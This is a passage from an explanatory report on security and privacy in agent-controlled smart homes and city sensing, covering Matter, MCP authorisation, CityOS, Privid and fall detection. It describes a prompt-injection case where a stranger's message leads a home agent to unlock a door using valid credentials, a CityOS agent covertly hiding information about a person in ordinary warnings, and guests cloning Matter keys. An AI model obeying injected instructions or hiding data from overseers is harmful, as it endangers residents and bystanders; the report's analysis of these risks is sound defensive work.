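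Other household tasks need outside information, but the possible harm varies. A calendar entry could reasonably determine when a car charges, provided a fixed rule guarantees enough charge for an emergency trip. Letting the same entry open a window is much harder to justify.

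## How do agents and devices prove who they are and what they may do?

Agents and devices prove who they are with digital credentials, such as certificates and access tokens. The system that receives a request checks the credential (authentication) and what its holder may do (authorisation). Delegation passes part of one party's authority to another, as when a user lets an agent act on their behalf.

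Suppose the tenant asks an assistant to let a cleaner in between two and four o'clock. The request passes along a chain:

1. The tenant signs in and delegates the job to the agent.
2. The agent arranges the visit with the cleaning company's agent, using a protocol such as A2A.
3. The agent calls a lock-control tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP).
4. The home's controller sends the command to the lock using Matter, a smart-home standard.
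5. The lock opens for the cleaner.

Google's Home MCP would block the third step, so assume that the tenant uses a service that lets agents unlock doors.

### How a lock joins the home

Matter lets devices from different manufacturers work together. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry group that develops it, published the current version, 1.6, in June 2026.

A Matter lock leaves the factory with a certificate that identifies its maker and model, and a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Attestation* and Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter network commissioning* describe how the home's controller, such as a hub or smart speaker, uses them when the tenant adds the lock:

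1. The tenant scans a code on the lock or its packaging. The code contains a passcode that lets the controller open an encrypted connection to the lock.
2. The controller sends a random number, and the lock signs it with its private key. Because the number is new each time, an impostor cannot replay an old answer.
3. The controller checks the signature and traces the certificate back to an issuer on a shared list of trusted authorities. It also checks a signed declaration that the model passed the Alliance's tests.
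4. The controller gives the lock a second certificate, which makes it a member of this home's network. Matter calls such a network a *fabric*.

If the check in the third step fails, the controller can stop or continue. A successful check shows that the lock is a genuine, certified product, but it may not show what software the lock is running, because reporting the firmware is optional.

**Access-control lists.** Each Matter device keeps a list of who may do what. The Matter SDK's *Access Control Guide* gives four levels of privilege: View, Operate, Manage and Administer. Each level includes those below it, and the controller that adds a device automatically becomes an administrator. The lock's list might look like this:

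| Who | Privilege | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Home controller | Administer | Whole lock |
| Agent's controller | Operate | Locking and unlocking |
| Hallway display | View | Whether the door is locked |

Matter requires devices to support only three access control entries per fabric, so three entries could fill the list on a basic lock. The entries identify devices or groups of devices, not people, and have no field for time. The list can therefore allow the agent's controller to open the door, but it cannot limit that permission to the cleaner or to two hours in the afternoon. A schedule in the lock or a rule in the controller would have to enforce the hours. If the agent sends its commands through the home controller instead of having its own entry, the lock treats them as commands from the administrator.

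### How a guest could keep control of a Matter home

*Things that Matter* (2026), a study of encrypted Matter traffic, cites a formal analysis that found Matter's foundations sound but identified weaknesses in some design choices and products. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (Nino, Minning and Guan, 2026) examined what someone such as a holiday guest, a landlord or a controlling partner could do with a short time alone in a home. It found seven flaws, three in Matter's design and four in how companies implement it.

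In the attack, the visitor copies secret keys from a controller or device and loads them onto a small hidden device. Other devices in the home cannot distinguish the copy from the original, because Matter recognises members by their credentials, not their hardware. The researchers tested this with two controllers, a commercial plug and bulb, and several development boards. Their copied controller could operate the devices, including ones added after the copy was made. Copying the plug's memory took about 20 minutes, and searching one controller's memory for keys took about 12 hours, so a weekend guest would have time for either. The household's certificates were valid for more than ten years by default.

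The attacker needs technical skill, devices with poorly protected keys, and somewhere to hide a device that stays connected to the home. Nino and colleagues installed software on their own controller to simulate one method of reading memory. They could not estimate how many products are vulnerable, but the commercial controller they tested did not encrypt its stored key for signing the home's certificates.

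Researchers propose four fixes: tie credentials to a physical feature of each chip, protect stored keys, make controllers and devices verify each other regularly, and scan the network for impostors. Manufacturers could encrypt stored keys without waiting for a new version of Matter.

### What an MCP token proves

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The protocol's versions are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28.

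In the example, the lock service refuses the agent's first request and directs the agent to an authorisation server. The tenant signs in there and approves certain permissions, called scopes, such as operating the lock. The server then issues an access token, which the agent attaches to every request. The lock service must check that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this service, so a token for the tenant's calendar would not open the door.

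Each service defines its own scopes, so a scope like "operate the lock" could cover one door or every door. The specification advises agents to request only the scopes they need and ask for more later. It also advises them to include previously requested scopes in each new request so that they do not lose them. An agent that needed the lock once could therefore keep that permission while doing unrelated work.

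The July 2026 version of MCP made six changes to authorisation. For example, if an authorisation server's response includes the server's identity, the agent must now check it. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that the changes introduce no fundamentally new concepts and mainly clarify how established OAuth practices apply to agents.

The whole scheme is optional, and many services do not use it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers on the internet:

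| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the unprotected servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. The researchers then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Of these servers, 96.6% had flaws in how they automatically registered new programs, which could, for example, let an attacker register a program that receives the user's approval.

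The 119 servers are not a random sample. All supported automatic registration, and the researchers had to exclude 316 others because of strict corporate access controls. The July specification discourages this type of registration but keeps it for compatibility, so the flaws may persist on older servers.

A server can also check a permission properly once and then apply it to the wrong caller. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed 6,137 MCP servers and found that in 46.4% of them, authorisation was missing, or was stored or reused regardless of who was calling. If the tenant's lock service had this flaw, another program that could reach it might open the door using the permission the tenant gave the agent. Neither study measured home services separately.

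### An agreement between two agents

A2A is a protocol for communication between agents. According to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, published in September 2026, version 1.0 represents remote agents, tasks and authentication requirements. The tenant's agent could use it to learn what credentials the cleaning company's agent requires and to track the booking as a task. Authentication can show that a message came from the company, but not that the person at the door is its cleaner.

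The company's agent also needs limits on what it can request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes SAGA, a proposed system that separates permission to contact an agent from permission to make later requests. Under such a system, the company's agent could confirm a time without being allowed to have the door opened.

Longer chains of agents are harder to check. If the company passes the job to a subcontractor, the tenant's agent may have to rely on an agent it has no information about. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it.

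### Valid credentials, wrong command

Suppose a stranger's message tricks the tenant's agent into opening the door at eleven in the morning. As in the calendar attack on Gemini, the attacker doesn't need to steal credentials, because the agent uses its own.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the MCP token valid for this service? | Yes |
| Does it cover unlocking? | Yes |
| Does the command come from a member of the home's fabric? | Yes |
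| May that member operate the lock? | Yes |
| Does the tenant want the door open now? | No protocol checks |

Huang and colleagues point out that when an agent makes a request through an MCP server, the services behind the server receive only the server's identity, not the agent's identity or the reason for the request.

A lock with a set schedule would reject the command at eleven, but the same message could still let a stranger in at half past two, when entry is allowed. Narrower permissions and restrictions inside the agent both reduce the harm a misled agent can do. If the tenant gave the cleaner an entry code directly, the agent would no longer decide whom to let in, although the cleaner could pass the code on.

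### Proposals for agent identities

Agents often act through their user's login, so a service cannot tell the agent from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent. A smart-lock service, for example, could then apply stricter rules to a tenant's agent than to the tenant.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) proposes extending OpenID Connect, an existing login standard. An agent's credentials would have to name whoever most recently delegated authority to it. They could also state the delegation's purpose and any limits, such as the cleaner's two-hour window. The field for limits is optional, though, and the lock service would still have to enforce them.

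Other proposals change how the tenant approves an action. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a method in which the login provider sends the approval request to the user's registered device, so the agent cannot answer on the user's behalf. SUDP, another system in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, ties each approval to a standard description of the operation, so approval to open the front door would not authorise a change to the lock's settings. This comes closest to closing the gap, but it relies on the tenant reading the description, which people often fail to do.

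The US standards agency NIST has a project on software and AI identity at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. According to *AI Identity*, the project identified the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to business adoption. Without a standard format, the lock service might not be able to interpret a permission that passed through several companies' agents.

The features that might protect the tenant's door are at very different stages:

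| Feature | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Matter device certificates | Deployed, but Nino and colleagues found that most consumer controllers let users override a failed check |
| Matter access-control lists | Deployed |
| Matter firmware reports | Optional |
| MCP authorisation | Optional and unevenly deployed |
| Regular checks on Matter controllers | Proposed |
| Time limits in an agent's credentials | Proposed |
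| Approval tied to one operation | Proposed |

### Cancelling a permission, moving out and selling a device

If the tenant cancels the cleaner at one o'clock, blocking the agent's token may not be enough, because the agent might already have scheduled the door to open or sent the cleaner a code. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that revocation invalidate active credentials, stop pending automated actions and, where applicable, trigger data deletion. MCP also allows refresh tokens, which let an agent obtain new access tokens without another sign-in, so the tenant may also have to cancel a refresh token.

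Revocation is harder when two people have authorised the same agent. VERA, a proposal described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, keeps a shared agent's access valid as long as one independent authorisation remains. A tenant who withdrew their authorisation could not accidentally cut off the agent their flatmate still uses, but that agent could still open the door.

*Delegation Rights* also calls for logs that record what an agent did, when, under what authorisation and whether it needed further confirmation. Such a log would help the tenant investigate the opening at eleven o'clock, but would not flag it as wrong, because the agent had permission.

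A Matter device can belong to several fabrics at once. Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter multiple fabrics feature* explains that every controller that adds the device gains administrator rights, even if the controllers belong to unrelated people. If a tenant and a flatmate each added the same lock to their own fabric, the tenant could still control it after moving out. The flatmate would have to remove the tenant's fabric from the lock, which also deletes the data associated with that fabric, according to the matter.js documentation. The flatmate would have to repeat this on any other device the tenant had added.

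Matter 1.6 offers a simpler arrangement, Joint Fabric, in which several controllers administer one fabric. A household can remove an administrator without removing the devices. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control* suggests using Joint Fabric for managed properties and for handing over new buildings. Each company decides whether and when to support it. Version 1.6 also splits the lists of revoked certificates into smaller parts that are easier to update. These lists help controllers reject untrustworthy products, but they do not remove a former resident's access.

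**Selling a device.** Before selling a device, the owner should remove it from every Matter fabric and reset it. Removing the last fabric may not erase everything, because manufacturers can change or disable what the device does at that point, as Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter fabric removal* shows. The owner also has to revoke any agent's access to the device and delete the device's history from the manufacturer's cloud, since Matter controls neither.

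## How can a city measure its streets without tracking people?

A city can measure its streets without tracking people by processing sensor data where it is collected, deleting the raw data quickly and releasing only totals with random noise added. To measure journeys across the city, it can ask people's own phones to contribute data instead of following people from camera to camera. *CityOS* (Cavicchioli, Xia and colleagues, May 2026) combines these methods in a research prototype.

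CityOS works like an operating system for street sensors, and applications can reach a camera only through it. The prototype uses narrow object detectors and trackers, not language-model agents. In tests, its totals were accurate for busy places and long periods, but totals for a single hour were often useless.

### Why notices and blurred faces fail

A city cannot ask people to accept terms before a camera above a junction records them, as a website can with its visitors, because they may carry no device and have no way to answer. If the city posts a notice on a lamppost, they can only accept the camera or take another street.

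Software can recognise people even when their faces are blurred, so blurring may not remove the need for consent. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, explains that such software uses clothing, body shape, posture and gait. Even if a system replaces a person's appearance with a synthetic one, their movements may still identify them. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024) tested face recognition against a model that compares whole bodies, using images of people whose clothes often covered part of the face. The whole-body model identified people better, and combining the two methods slightly reduced accuracy.

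Blurring software also has to find every person in every frame, since one missed frame can expose someone. *Privid* (2021), a paper on an earlier system for analysing public video, reports that a leading detector of the time missed 76% of the people and vehicles in one city street scene. Detectors have improved since then, but the software still cannot identify the people it has missed.

Records without images can identify people too. If a dot on a map leaves the same building at 5.40 every morning, a neighbour may know who it is. Cavicchioli and colleagues cite New York's bike-share data, in which an analyst could re-identify a high proportion of rides with very little outside information.

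### Three tiers of access

The design of CityOS is based on a comparison with the web. Advertisers wanted to know whether people who saw an advert later bought the product. Browsers offered no private way to measure this, so the industry tracked people from site to site. Cavicchioli and colleagues fear that cities will repeat this mistake if the easiest way to count cyclists is to stream all the video to a central server.

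CityOS therefore puts a computer, called a node, at each junction or station. Outside developers can run applications on the node, but the rules become stricter as an application covers more time or more places.

| Tier | What the application uses | What it can release | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the scene | Live sensor data, kept for seconds or minutes | Short-lived messages to nearby devices | Warning a pedestrian about a car |
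| One place over time | Objects detected at that place | Totals with noise | Bicycle counts at a junction |
| Several places | Encrypted reports from people's devices | Combined totals with noise | Popular metro routes |

### Deleting data at the junction

In the first tier, each application runs in a container, a sealed environment without network access or permanent storage. Before the container reaches its age limit, CityOS starts a second one and sends both the same video. When the second has processed enough video to take over, CityOS destroys the first and everything in its memory. A collision-warning application needs only two seconds of history to detect whether a car and a pedestrian are on course to collide.

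The application sends its warnings by a short-range signal, such as a private 5G cell that covers 100 to 300 metres, but someone nearby could still record them. To find out how much an eavesdropper could collect, the researchers simulated an hour of traffic at about 540 junctions in Midtown Manhattan. They let each attacker read everything in the node's output memory on arrival.

| Attacker | Activity captured, 30-second limit | Activity captured, 5-minute limit |
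|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.05% | 0.41% |
| Cyclist | 0.09% | 0.84% |
| Car | 0.11% | 0.95% |
| Fixed device in Times Square | About 0.1% | About 0.1% |

A rough calculation explains the result for the car, which reached about 147 junctions. With a 30-second limit, the memory holds about 15 seconds of activity on average, so the attacker collects about 37 minutes out of 540 junction-hours, or 0.11%. The percentage is low partly because the area is large, and it is a poor measure of the risk to any one person on the attacker's route.

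A popular phone app that recorded the messages on thousands of devices could capture far more. Cavicchioli and colleagues leave that problem mainly to regulation and claim no formal privacy guarantee for this tier. But by default, applications receive bounding boxes, object types and temporary tracking numbers, not pictures.

Frequent deletion reduces performance on small computers. The system lost almost no video frames on a desktop graphics card once containers lasted at least ten seconds, but on a processor more typical of street equipment it lost about 17% of frames no matter how long the containers lasted.

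Someone who breaks into the node could find more than an eavesdropper could, because CityOS's own trusted services may keep data for days. That would still be less than the month of recordings on Flock's exposed cameras.

### What differential privacy promises

The second tier sends statistics to outsiders, and even a plain total can reveal something about one person. If only one resident of a street cycles to an early shift, a count of one bicycle at 4 a.m. shows that person went to work.

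Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn in this way by adding randomness. Let *M* be the procedure that produces the published result, and let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. The procedure is *ε*-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Epsilon (*ε*) sets how much one person's presence can change the probability of any result. The probability can rise by a factor of at most 1.11 at an epsilon of 0.1, 2.72 at an epsilon of 1, and about 148 at an epsilon of 5. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy but needs more noise.

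The amount of noise also depends on *sensitivity* (Δ), the most that one person can change the true answer. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides. Its scale, *b*, is also the average size of the error:

*b* = Δ ÷ *ε*

If the true count is *c*, the probability density of publishing *x* is (1 ÷ 2*b*) × e^(−|*x* − *c*| ÷ *b*). Adding or removing one person moves *c* by at most Δ, so the density changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ ÷ *b*), which equals e^*ε*, the limit in the definition.

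Privacy losses add up, so two counts that each use an epsilon of 0.5 can result in a total loss of 1 for one person. A *privacy budget* caps this total. Once a person's budget for a period runs out, the system can't release anything else that depends on their data. The mathematics does not determine how large the budget should be. NIST published guidelines on differential privacy in 2025, and co-author Gary Howarth said there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

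### Adding noise to a count of 60 cyclists

Suppose 60 cyclists pass a junction in an hour and the city publishes the count with simple Laplace noise at an epsilon of 1. The table compares the two sensitivities that CityOS uses in its tests.

| | Sensitivity 9 | Sensitivity 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise scale | 9 ÷ 1 = 9 | 100 ÷ 1 = 100 |
| Average error | 9 cyclists (15%) | 100 cyclists (167%) |
| Range of 95% of results | 33 to 87 | −240 to 360 |

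A planner could tell this hour from an empty one with a sensitivity of 9, but a sensitivity of 100 would make the result almost worthless. The noise does not grow with the count, so an average error of nine would be only 1.5% if 600 cyclists passed.

The higher sensitivity applies when a developer supplies the counting program. CityOS treats that program as untrusted, so the sensitivity has to allow for one person accounting for the entire count, up to a ceiling that the developer declares. CityOS cuts off any count above the ceiling, which was 100 in the tests. The lower sensitivity applies when CityOS uses its own detector and tracker.

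CityOS uses a more elaborate mechanism than the one in this example. A planner who adds up 12 hourly counts also adds up the noise in each. One solution is to publish noisy totals for longer blocks as well, such as two, four and eight hours, so that the planner can cover any period by adding only a few totals. The prototype uses a more efficient relative of this method, the Toeplitz mechanism, with noise from a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. This version of differential privacy allows a very small departure from the epsilon limit.

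The researchers applied it to 30 days of bicycle counts from New York's Williamsburg Bridge. They measured the root mean square relative error, where 0.29 means a count is typically off by about 29%. At an epsilon of 1 and a sensitivity of 9, the error was 2.77 for one-hour counts, 0.29 for six-hour counts and 0.08 for twelve-hour counts. With a sensitivity of 100, the six-hour error was 3.21.

A twelve-hour period contains only 12 times as many bicycles on average as a one-hour period, but the improvement is about 35-fold, probably because hours with almost no cyclists dominate the one-hour figure. An error of nine matters far more when three cyclists pass than when 300 do, so rush-hour counts may be much better than 2.77 suggests.

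A twelve-hour total with an 8% error could help a city decide where to widen a cycle lane. It would not help time a traffic light, but a controller at the junction can do that using exact live counts through the first tier.

### Why the accurate counts rest on an assumption

The sensitivity of 9 comes from an experiment rather than a proof. CityOS's tracker gives each person a temporary number and discards all the numbers after a few minutes. A perfect tracker would give each person only one number and count them once. But if a pedestrian disappears behind a lorry, the tracker may assign them a new number when they reappear and count them twice.

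Cavicchioli and colleagues ran their tracker on four public videos from fixed cameras and matched its output to 191 people. It gave 56.5% of them a single number and no one more than nine. The researchers used that maximum, which covers everyone in the videos but may not cover everyone who walks past a real camera. If someone received 12 numbers, simple Laplace noise designed for nine numbers would give that person an epsilon of 1.33 instead of 1.

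The tracker would normally run for a few minutes, but the test videos lasted only 17 to 35 seconds, and the researchers acknowledge that longer footage may produce more errors. They tested the tracker on pedestrians, while the accuracy test used bicycle data from a counter on the bridge's cycle path. The reported errors therefore include the effect of the noise but not of a camera missing or double-counting cyclists.

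An appendix to the paper gives the sensitivity as 5 rather than 9, but the results fit 9. The six-hour error is about 11 times as large at a sensitivity of 100, which is about 11 times 9.

The city has to choose between a sound privacy guarantee with very noisy counts and useful counts with a guarantee that depends on the tracker. The researchers suggest developing trackers with error limits that a formal proof could include.

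Either guarantee covers one person at one place for a few minutes. If each crossing added an epsilon of 1, someone who cycled over the bridge twice a day for 20 days could reach a total of 40, which is far too high to provide meaningful privacy. Nodes broadcast the privacy loss so that a phone can keep a running total for its owner. People without phones don't get this total, and a phone cannot stop a node from counting its owner.

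### Measuring metro journeys through phones

The third tier measures journeys between places, such as trips on New York's subway, where passengers tap in but not out. It adapts Attribution, a draft web standard for measuring adverts without tracking people across sites:

1. A node at the entrance broadcasts a request, and the passenger's phone stores the station and the time.
2. At the exit, the phone recognises that its owner is leaving and prepares an encrypted report with the entry station and the journey time.
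3. The phone deducts the cost from its owner's weekly privacy budget. Once the budget has run out, it sends encrypted blanks.
4. A service combines the reports, adds noise and releases only the totals. It does this in a trusted execution environment, which is meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading the data, or splits the calculation among several parties.

The researchers estimated the accuracy using smart-card records of 29.2 million metro trips by 4.97 million people in Hangzhou, China. Each report used an epsilon of 0.5. The table shows the relative error in the number of trips between pairs of stations.

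| Weekly budget | Trips it covers | Error in weekly totals | Error in daily totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| No limit | All | 0.0025 | 0.016 |

A budget of 1 leaves out most of a commuter's trips in a week, while a budget of 5 covers every trip for 93% of passengers, which explains the sharp improvement. But for someone who uses the whole budget, raising it from 1 to 5 increases the maximum change in the probability of a result from a factor of 2.72 to a factor of 148. A person who makes a single trip has a privacy loss of only 0.5 under either budget.

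Hourly estimates are inaccurate at any budget, with an error of 0.32 even with no limit. An average pair of stations has about nine trips an hour, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.83, so noise alone produces an error of about 0.31. To reduce the error, the city would have to combine more hours or use a larger epsilon for each trip.

These results assume that every passenger carries a participating phone and that each phone correctly detects when its owner leaves the metro. If a phone records a change of trains as an exit, it adds a false journey. When the F1 score for detecting exits was 0.9, the weekly error rose to as much as 0.49.

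Cavicchioli and colleagues expect phones to do better than that, because their motion classifier scored 0.978 on noisy data. However, that classifier distinguishes walking, cycling and driving, so it can't separate passengers who are leaving from those changing trains, since both groups walk. The method that matches a phone to a particular person in the camera's view scored only 0.72. The low errors in the table are therefore closer to a best case than to what a city should expect.

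Passengers without phones would be missing from the totals, so a city could neglect routes they use more than other passengers do. The third tier also lacks a complete privacy proof. The researchers argue informally that it inherits Attribution's guarantees and are still working on a formal proof.

### How Privid protects video that a city keeps

With *Privid*, the camera's owner keeps the video, and the system controls what outsiders can learn from it. Privid protects anything visible for less than a set time, including a face, a bag or a way of walking, without trying to find each person.

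The owner only has to estimate how long people stay in view, which is easier than finding them in every frame. In the street scene where the detector missed 76% of people and vehicles, its estimate of the longest stay was 354 seconds, safely above the true figure of 270.

Privid cuts the video into short chunks and runs the outsider's program on each one separately. Suppose the owner wants to protect anyone who appears twice for up to 30 seconds each time. If the chunks last five seconds, each appearance can touch seven of them, because it may begin at the very end of a chunk. If the program can report ten rows of data per chunk, the sensitivity of a simple count is:

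2 appearances × 7 chunks × 10 rows = 140

Noise of that size would ruin an hourly count on a quiet street but barely affect a monthly total in the tens of thousands. The owner can reduce the noise by masking places where people linger, such as benches and parking spaces. In three test videos, masks shortened the longest visible stay by a factor of 1.7 to 9.7.

Privid reports accuracy of 79% to 99% relative to the same analysis without privacy protection, with an epsilon of 1 for each question. The lowest figure was for a twelve-hour count of people walking towards a university campus. Each video frame has its own privacy budget, and the system rejects questions about a frame once that budget has run out.

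CityOS applies the same reasoning to untrusted counting programs. The main difference is that CityOS deletes the footage, while Privid works on video the owner keeps, so a planner can still get answers to new questions about last month's traffic. But anyone who breaks into the owner's archive can see everything, and Privid offers no protection against the owner. The accuracy figures do not show which system is better, because the tests used different tasks and measures.

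### What New York does on its streets

New York already uses a simpler design to count street users with cameras. In April 2023, the city's transport department announced a trial of 12 sensors on light poles (NYC DOT, 2023). Each sensor processes video on the device, deletes it almost immediately and keeps counts, speeds and paths of travel. The department was satisfied with the sensors' accuracy by day and night, according to the City of New York's *Sensing Street Activity with Computer Vision*. In June 2026, the department announced that it would expand the network from 20 locations to 100 (NYC DOT, 2026).

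The supplier, VivaCity, says the sensors recorded more than 25 million movements in six months, including about 3 million by cyclists. The city has used the data to adjust traffic signals and reduce conflicts between cyclists and motor vehicles.

New York deletes video on the device, much like CityOS's first tier, but sends the results to a central database. In its announcements, the city calls the data anonymous but does not mention differential privacy or a privacy budget. An exact path across a junction probably identifies nobody on a busy avenue, but a neighbour might recognise whose it is on a quiet street before dawn. The risk would grow if the city published detailed records, and in its 2023 announcement it promised to release data sets from the trial to the public.

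Adding noise could also destroy a safety benefit of exact data. New York wants to use near-misses to find dangerous junctions before anyone gets hurt. If a junction had three near-misses in a month, an average error of nine would hide them. Even with a sensitivity of 1 and an epsilon of 1, the average error would be a third of the total.

### Who controls the node?

A promise about what a sensor will be used for may not hold if its owner finds another use for it. Wray (2023) reports that San Diego began installing 3,200 streetlights with cameras and sensors in 2017, partly to improve parking and traffic management. Police then used the footage to investigate crimes. Voice of San Diego notes that city officials never mentioned this use when they presented the project.

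San Diego's mayor ordered the cameras and sensors turned off in September 2020. The police later resumed using streetlight cameras, but the San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy Smart Streetlight Camera* (2025) stated that pedestrian and bicycle counts "will not be collected". The cameras no longer did the counting they were originally meant for, but the police still used them for the surveillance that had worried residents.

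The Dutch city of Enschede used Wi-Fi signals to measure how busy its centre was. According to Wray (2021), the data protection authority fined the city €600,000 because the system made it possible to track people, although the authority found no evidence that this had happened. The city replied, "We do not follow, we only count". Computable reports that a district court later sided with Enschede.

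CityOS would make such a change of purpose harder for an application developer, who never controls the raw video. It would restrain the city much less. Cavicchioli and colleagues treat the nodes as trusted and exclude broad government surveillance from their threat model. They rely on policy to stop an authority that runs all the nodes from combining the data. A city that owned the nodes could also replace the software with a version that keeps everything. Residents would need outside inspections to know which version was running.

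It is also unclear how well CityOS would contain a language-model agent, because the researchers did not test one. Proposals for urban sensing already use such agents. *AgentSense* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses several to decide which people should collect data, where and when, and evaluates the plans on measures such as coverage, cost and fairness.

An agent in CityOS's first tier would have no network access, so its model would have to run on the node, which may be too small for a capable one. A sign in front of the camera might still hijack the agent, but the agent could not send video to a distant attacker. However, it could hide information about a particular person in an ordinary-looking warning for an accomplice's phone to pick up. The researchers describe how malicious applications could do the same and say this is difficult to detect by technical means alone.

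## What does privacy cost a home that senses continuously?

A home can protect privacy with little loss of function when the task is narrow. A fall detector can work without sending anyone a picture, and an electricity meter can report often enough to support cheap car charging without showing when someone boils a kettle. The trade-off is harder when a household wants an assistant to understand speech or interpret a scene, because the most capable models run in the cloud. The household must then either accept a weaker local model or trust the company that runs the server.

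### Detecting a fall without a camera

Many falls happen in bedrooms and bathrooms, where people least want a camera. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) cites a study of people over 90 who had fallen. About 80% had been unable to get up on their own at least once, 30% had spent an hour or longer on the floor, and in most falls nobody used the call alarm.

*Fall Detection in Elderly People* (Gorce and Jacquier-Bret, 2025) reviewed 80 studies. On average, wearable sensors detected 87.5% of falls, sensors placed around the room detected 89.2%, and combinations of the two detected 97.6%. The table's results for cameras, depth sensors, radar and wearables come from this review. Its thermal result comes from *TaFall* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and its Wi-Fi results come from *Robust Cross-Domain WiFi Fall Detection via Physics-Driven Attention-Enhanced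 Transformers* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026).

| Sensor | Result, mostly with staged falls | What it still records |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 100% accuracy in the best study | Faces, clothing, visitors, papers on a desk |
| Depth sensor | 99.98% accuracy in one study | Body shape, posture, layout of the room |
| Thermal array | 98.3% of falls detected | Posture, movement, number of people |
| Radar | 99.5% accuracy in one study | Position and movement, possibly identity |
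| Wi-Fi | 88.3% to 98.8% accuracy in unfamiliar rooms | Presence and movement, possibly identity |
| Wearable | 87.5% of falls detected on average | The wearer's movements, but not a visitor's |

These figures suggest that a household loses little accuracy by giving up the camera, at least in tests where volunteers fall on cue. Each study used its own volunteers, rooms and measures, so the figures can't be used to rank the sensors.

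Real falls are harder to detect than staged ones. *Radar-Based Fall Detection for Assisted Living* (2026) notes that many radar detectors learn from scripted falls by young volunteers or mannequins, which under-represent fainting and slow collapses. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors on watches and phones also perform notably worse in live use than on recorded data. Junca and Junca cite a test of 13 wearable algorithms on 29 real falls, which detected 57% of the falls on average and raised between 3 and 85 false alarms a day.

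*Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* reports a better result. Participants wore sensors linked to beacons around their homes, and the system detected 92% of falls with 0.65 false alarms a day. The article converts this to two or three a week, but it is between four and five. The data contained only 270 seconds of falling.

Wi-Fi fall detection can also be less accurate in unfamiliar rooms. A person's movement changes how radio signals reflect, and software can learn the pattern a fall makes, but it may learn the room's walls and furniture too. The Wi-Fi system in the table was 99.5% accurate when its training data included every room. In four tests in unfamiliar rooms, accuracy ranged from 88.3% to 98.8%, and the paper's abstract gives only the highest figure. The abstract also reports 97.6% accuracy for falls behind obstacles, but that model was trained on data from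 the same room, and accuracy in a new room was 92.9%.

**False alarms** can lead a household to switch the detector off. Li and colleagues point out that even a 2% false-alarm rate would produce about 29 false alarms a day if a detector makes one decision a minute. Their thermal detector had a rate of 0.00126% over 27 days in four homes, which would mean one false alarm every 55 days at the same decision frequency.

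In a small bathroom trial, the same detector caught all 25 falls and raised one false alarm. *P2MFDS* (2025), which combines radar with a vibration sensor, reached 95.0% accuracy in bathrooms but missed about one fall in eight.

Good fall detection does not necessarily prevent injuries. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a review of trials in hospitals and care homes, found no confirmed reduction in total or injurious falls. Most detectors respond only after a fall, so for someone who lives alone, a fairer measure would be how long the person waits for help.

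### What a blurrier picture costs

Junca and Junca measured how lower resolution affects fall detection. They work for Senecta, which is developing a home monitor with a thermal camera, and they used Gemini 3.8 Flash to analyze short clips. On laboratory recordings of staged falls, the model detected 69% of falls at 32 × 24 pixels, 48% at 16 × 12 and 34% at 8 × 6. These figures exclude falls from a bed, which the model never detected. At the lowest resolution, a person near the bottom of the picture shrank to a few warm blocks, and the model often inferred that the person had left the frame.

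Detection also depended on the wording of the model's instructions, which included a sentence saying that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. When the researchers removed that sentence, detection at 32 × 24 rose from 69% to 83%, so a household could lose a good deal of accuracy for reasons unrelated to privacy.

They also recorded an occupied bedroom at 160 × 120 pixels, with sound. The model raised no false alarms in 395 clips from 76 hours of ordinary life, but it detected only four of the nine staged falls visible to the camera. Without the sentence about going out of view, it detected all nine but also mistook two deliberate lie-downs for falls. Two conventional detectors detected 94% and 100% of the laboratory falls, but raised 23.9 and 14.2 false alarms a day, respectively, in the bedroom.

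This prototype used a thermal camera, which records less than an ordinary one, but it archived the raw data continuously and sent clips, including sound, to Google's servers. In ordinary life it produced about 125 clips a day, or roughly 40 to 60 minutes of recording. Half its answers took more than 21 seconds, and one in ten took more than 74.

Removing the sound would protect conversations. The model caught four of the nine visible falls with sound and two without it. With an earlier set of instructions, it caught five with sound and six without it, so nine falls are too few to show how much sound helps the model detect falls.

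### Can radar or Wi-Fi tell who is at home?

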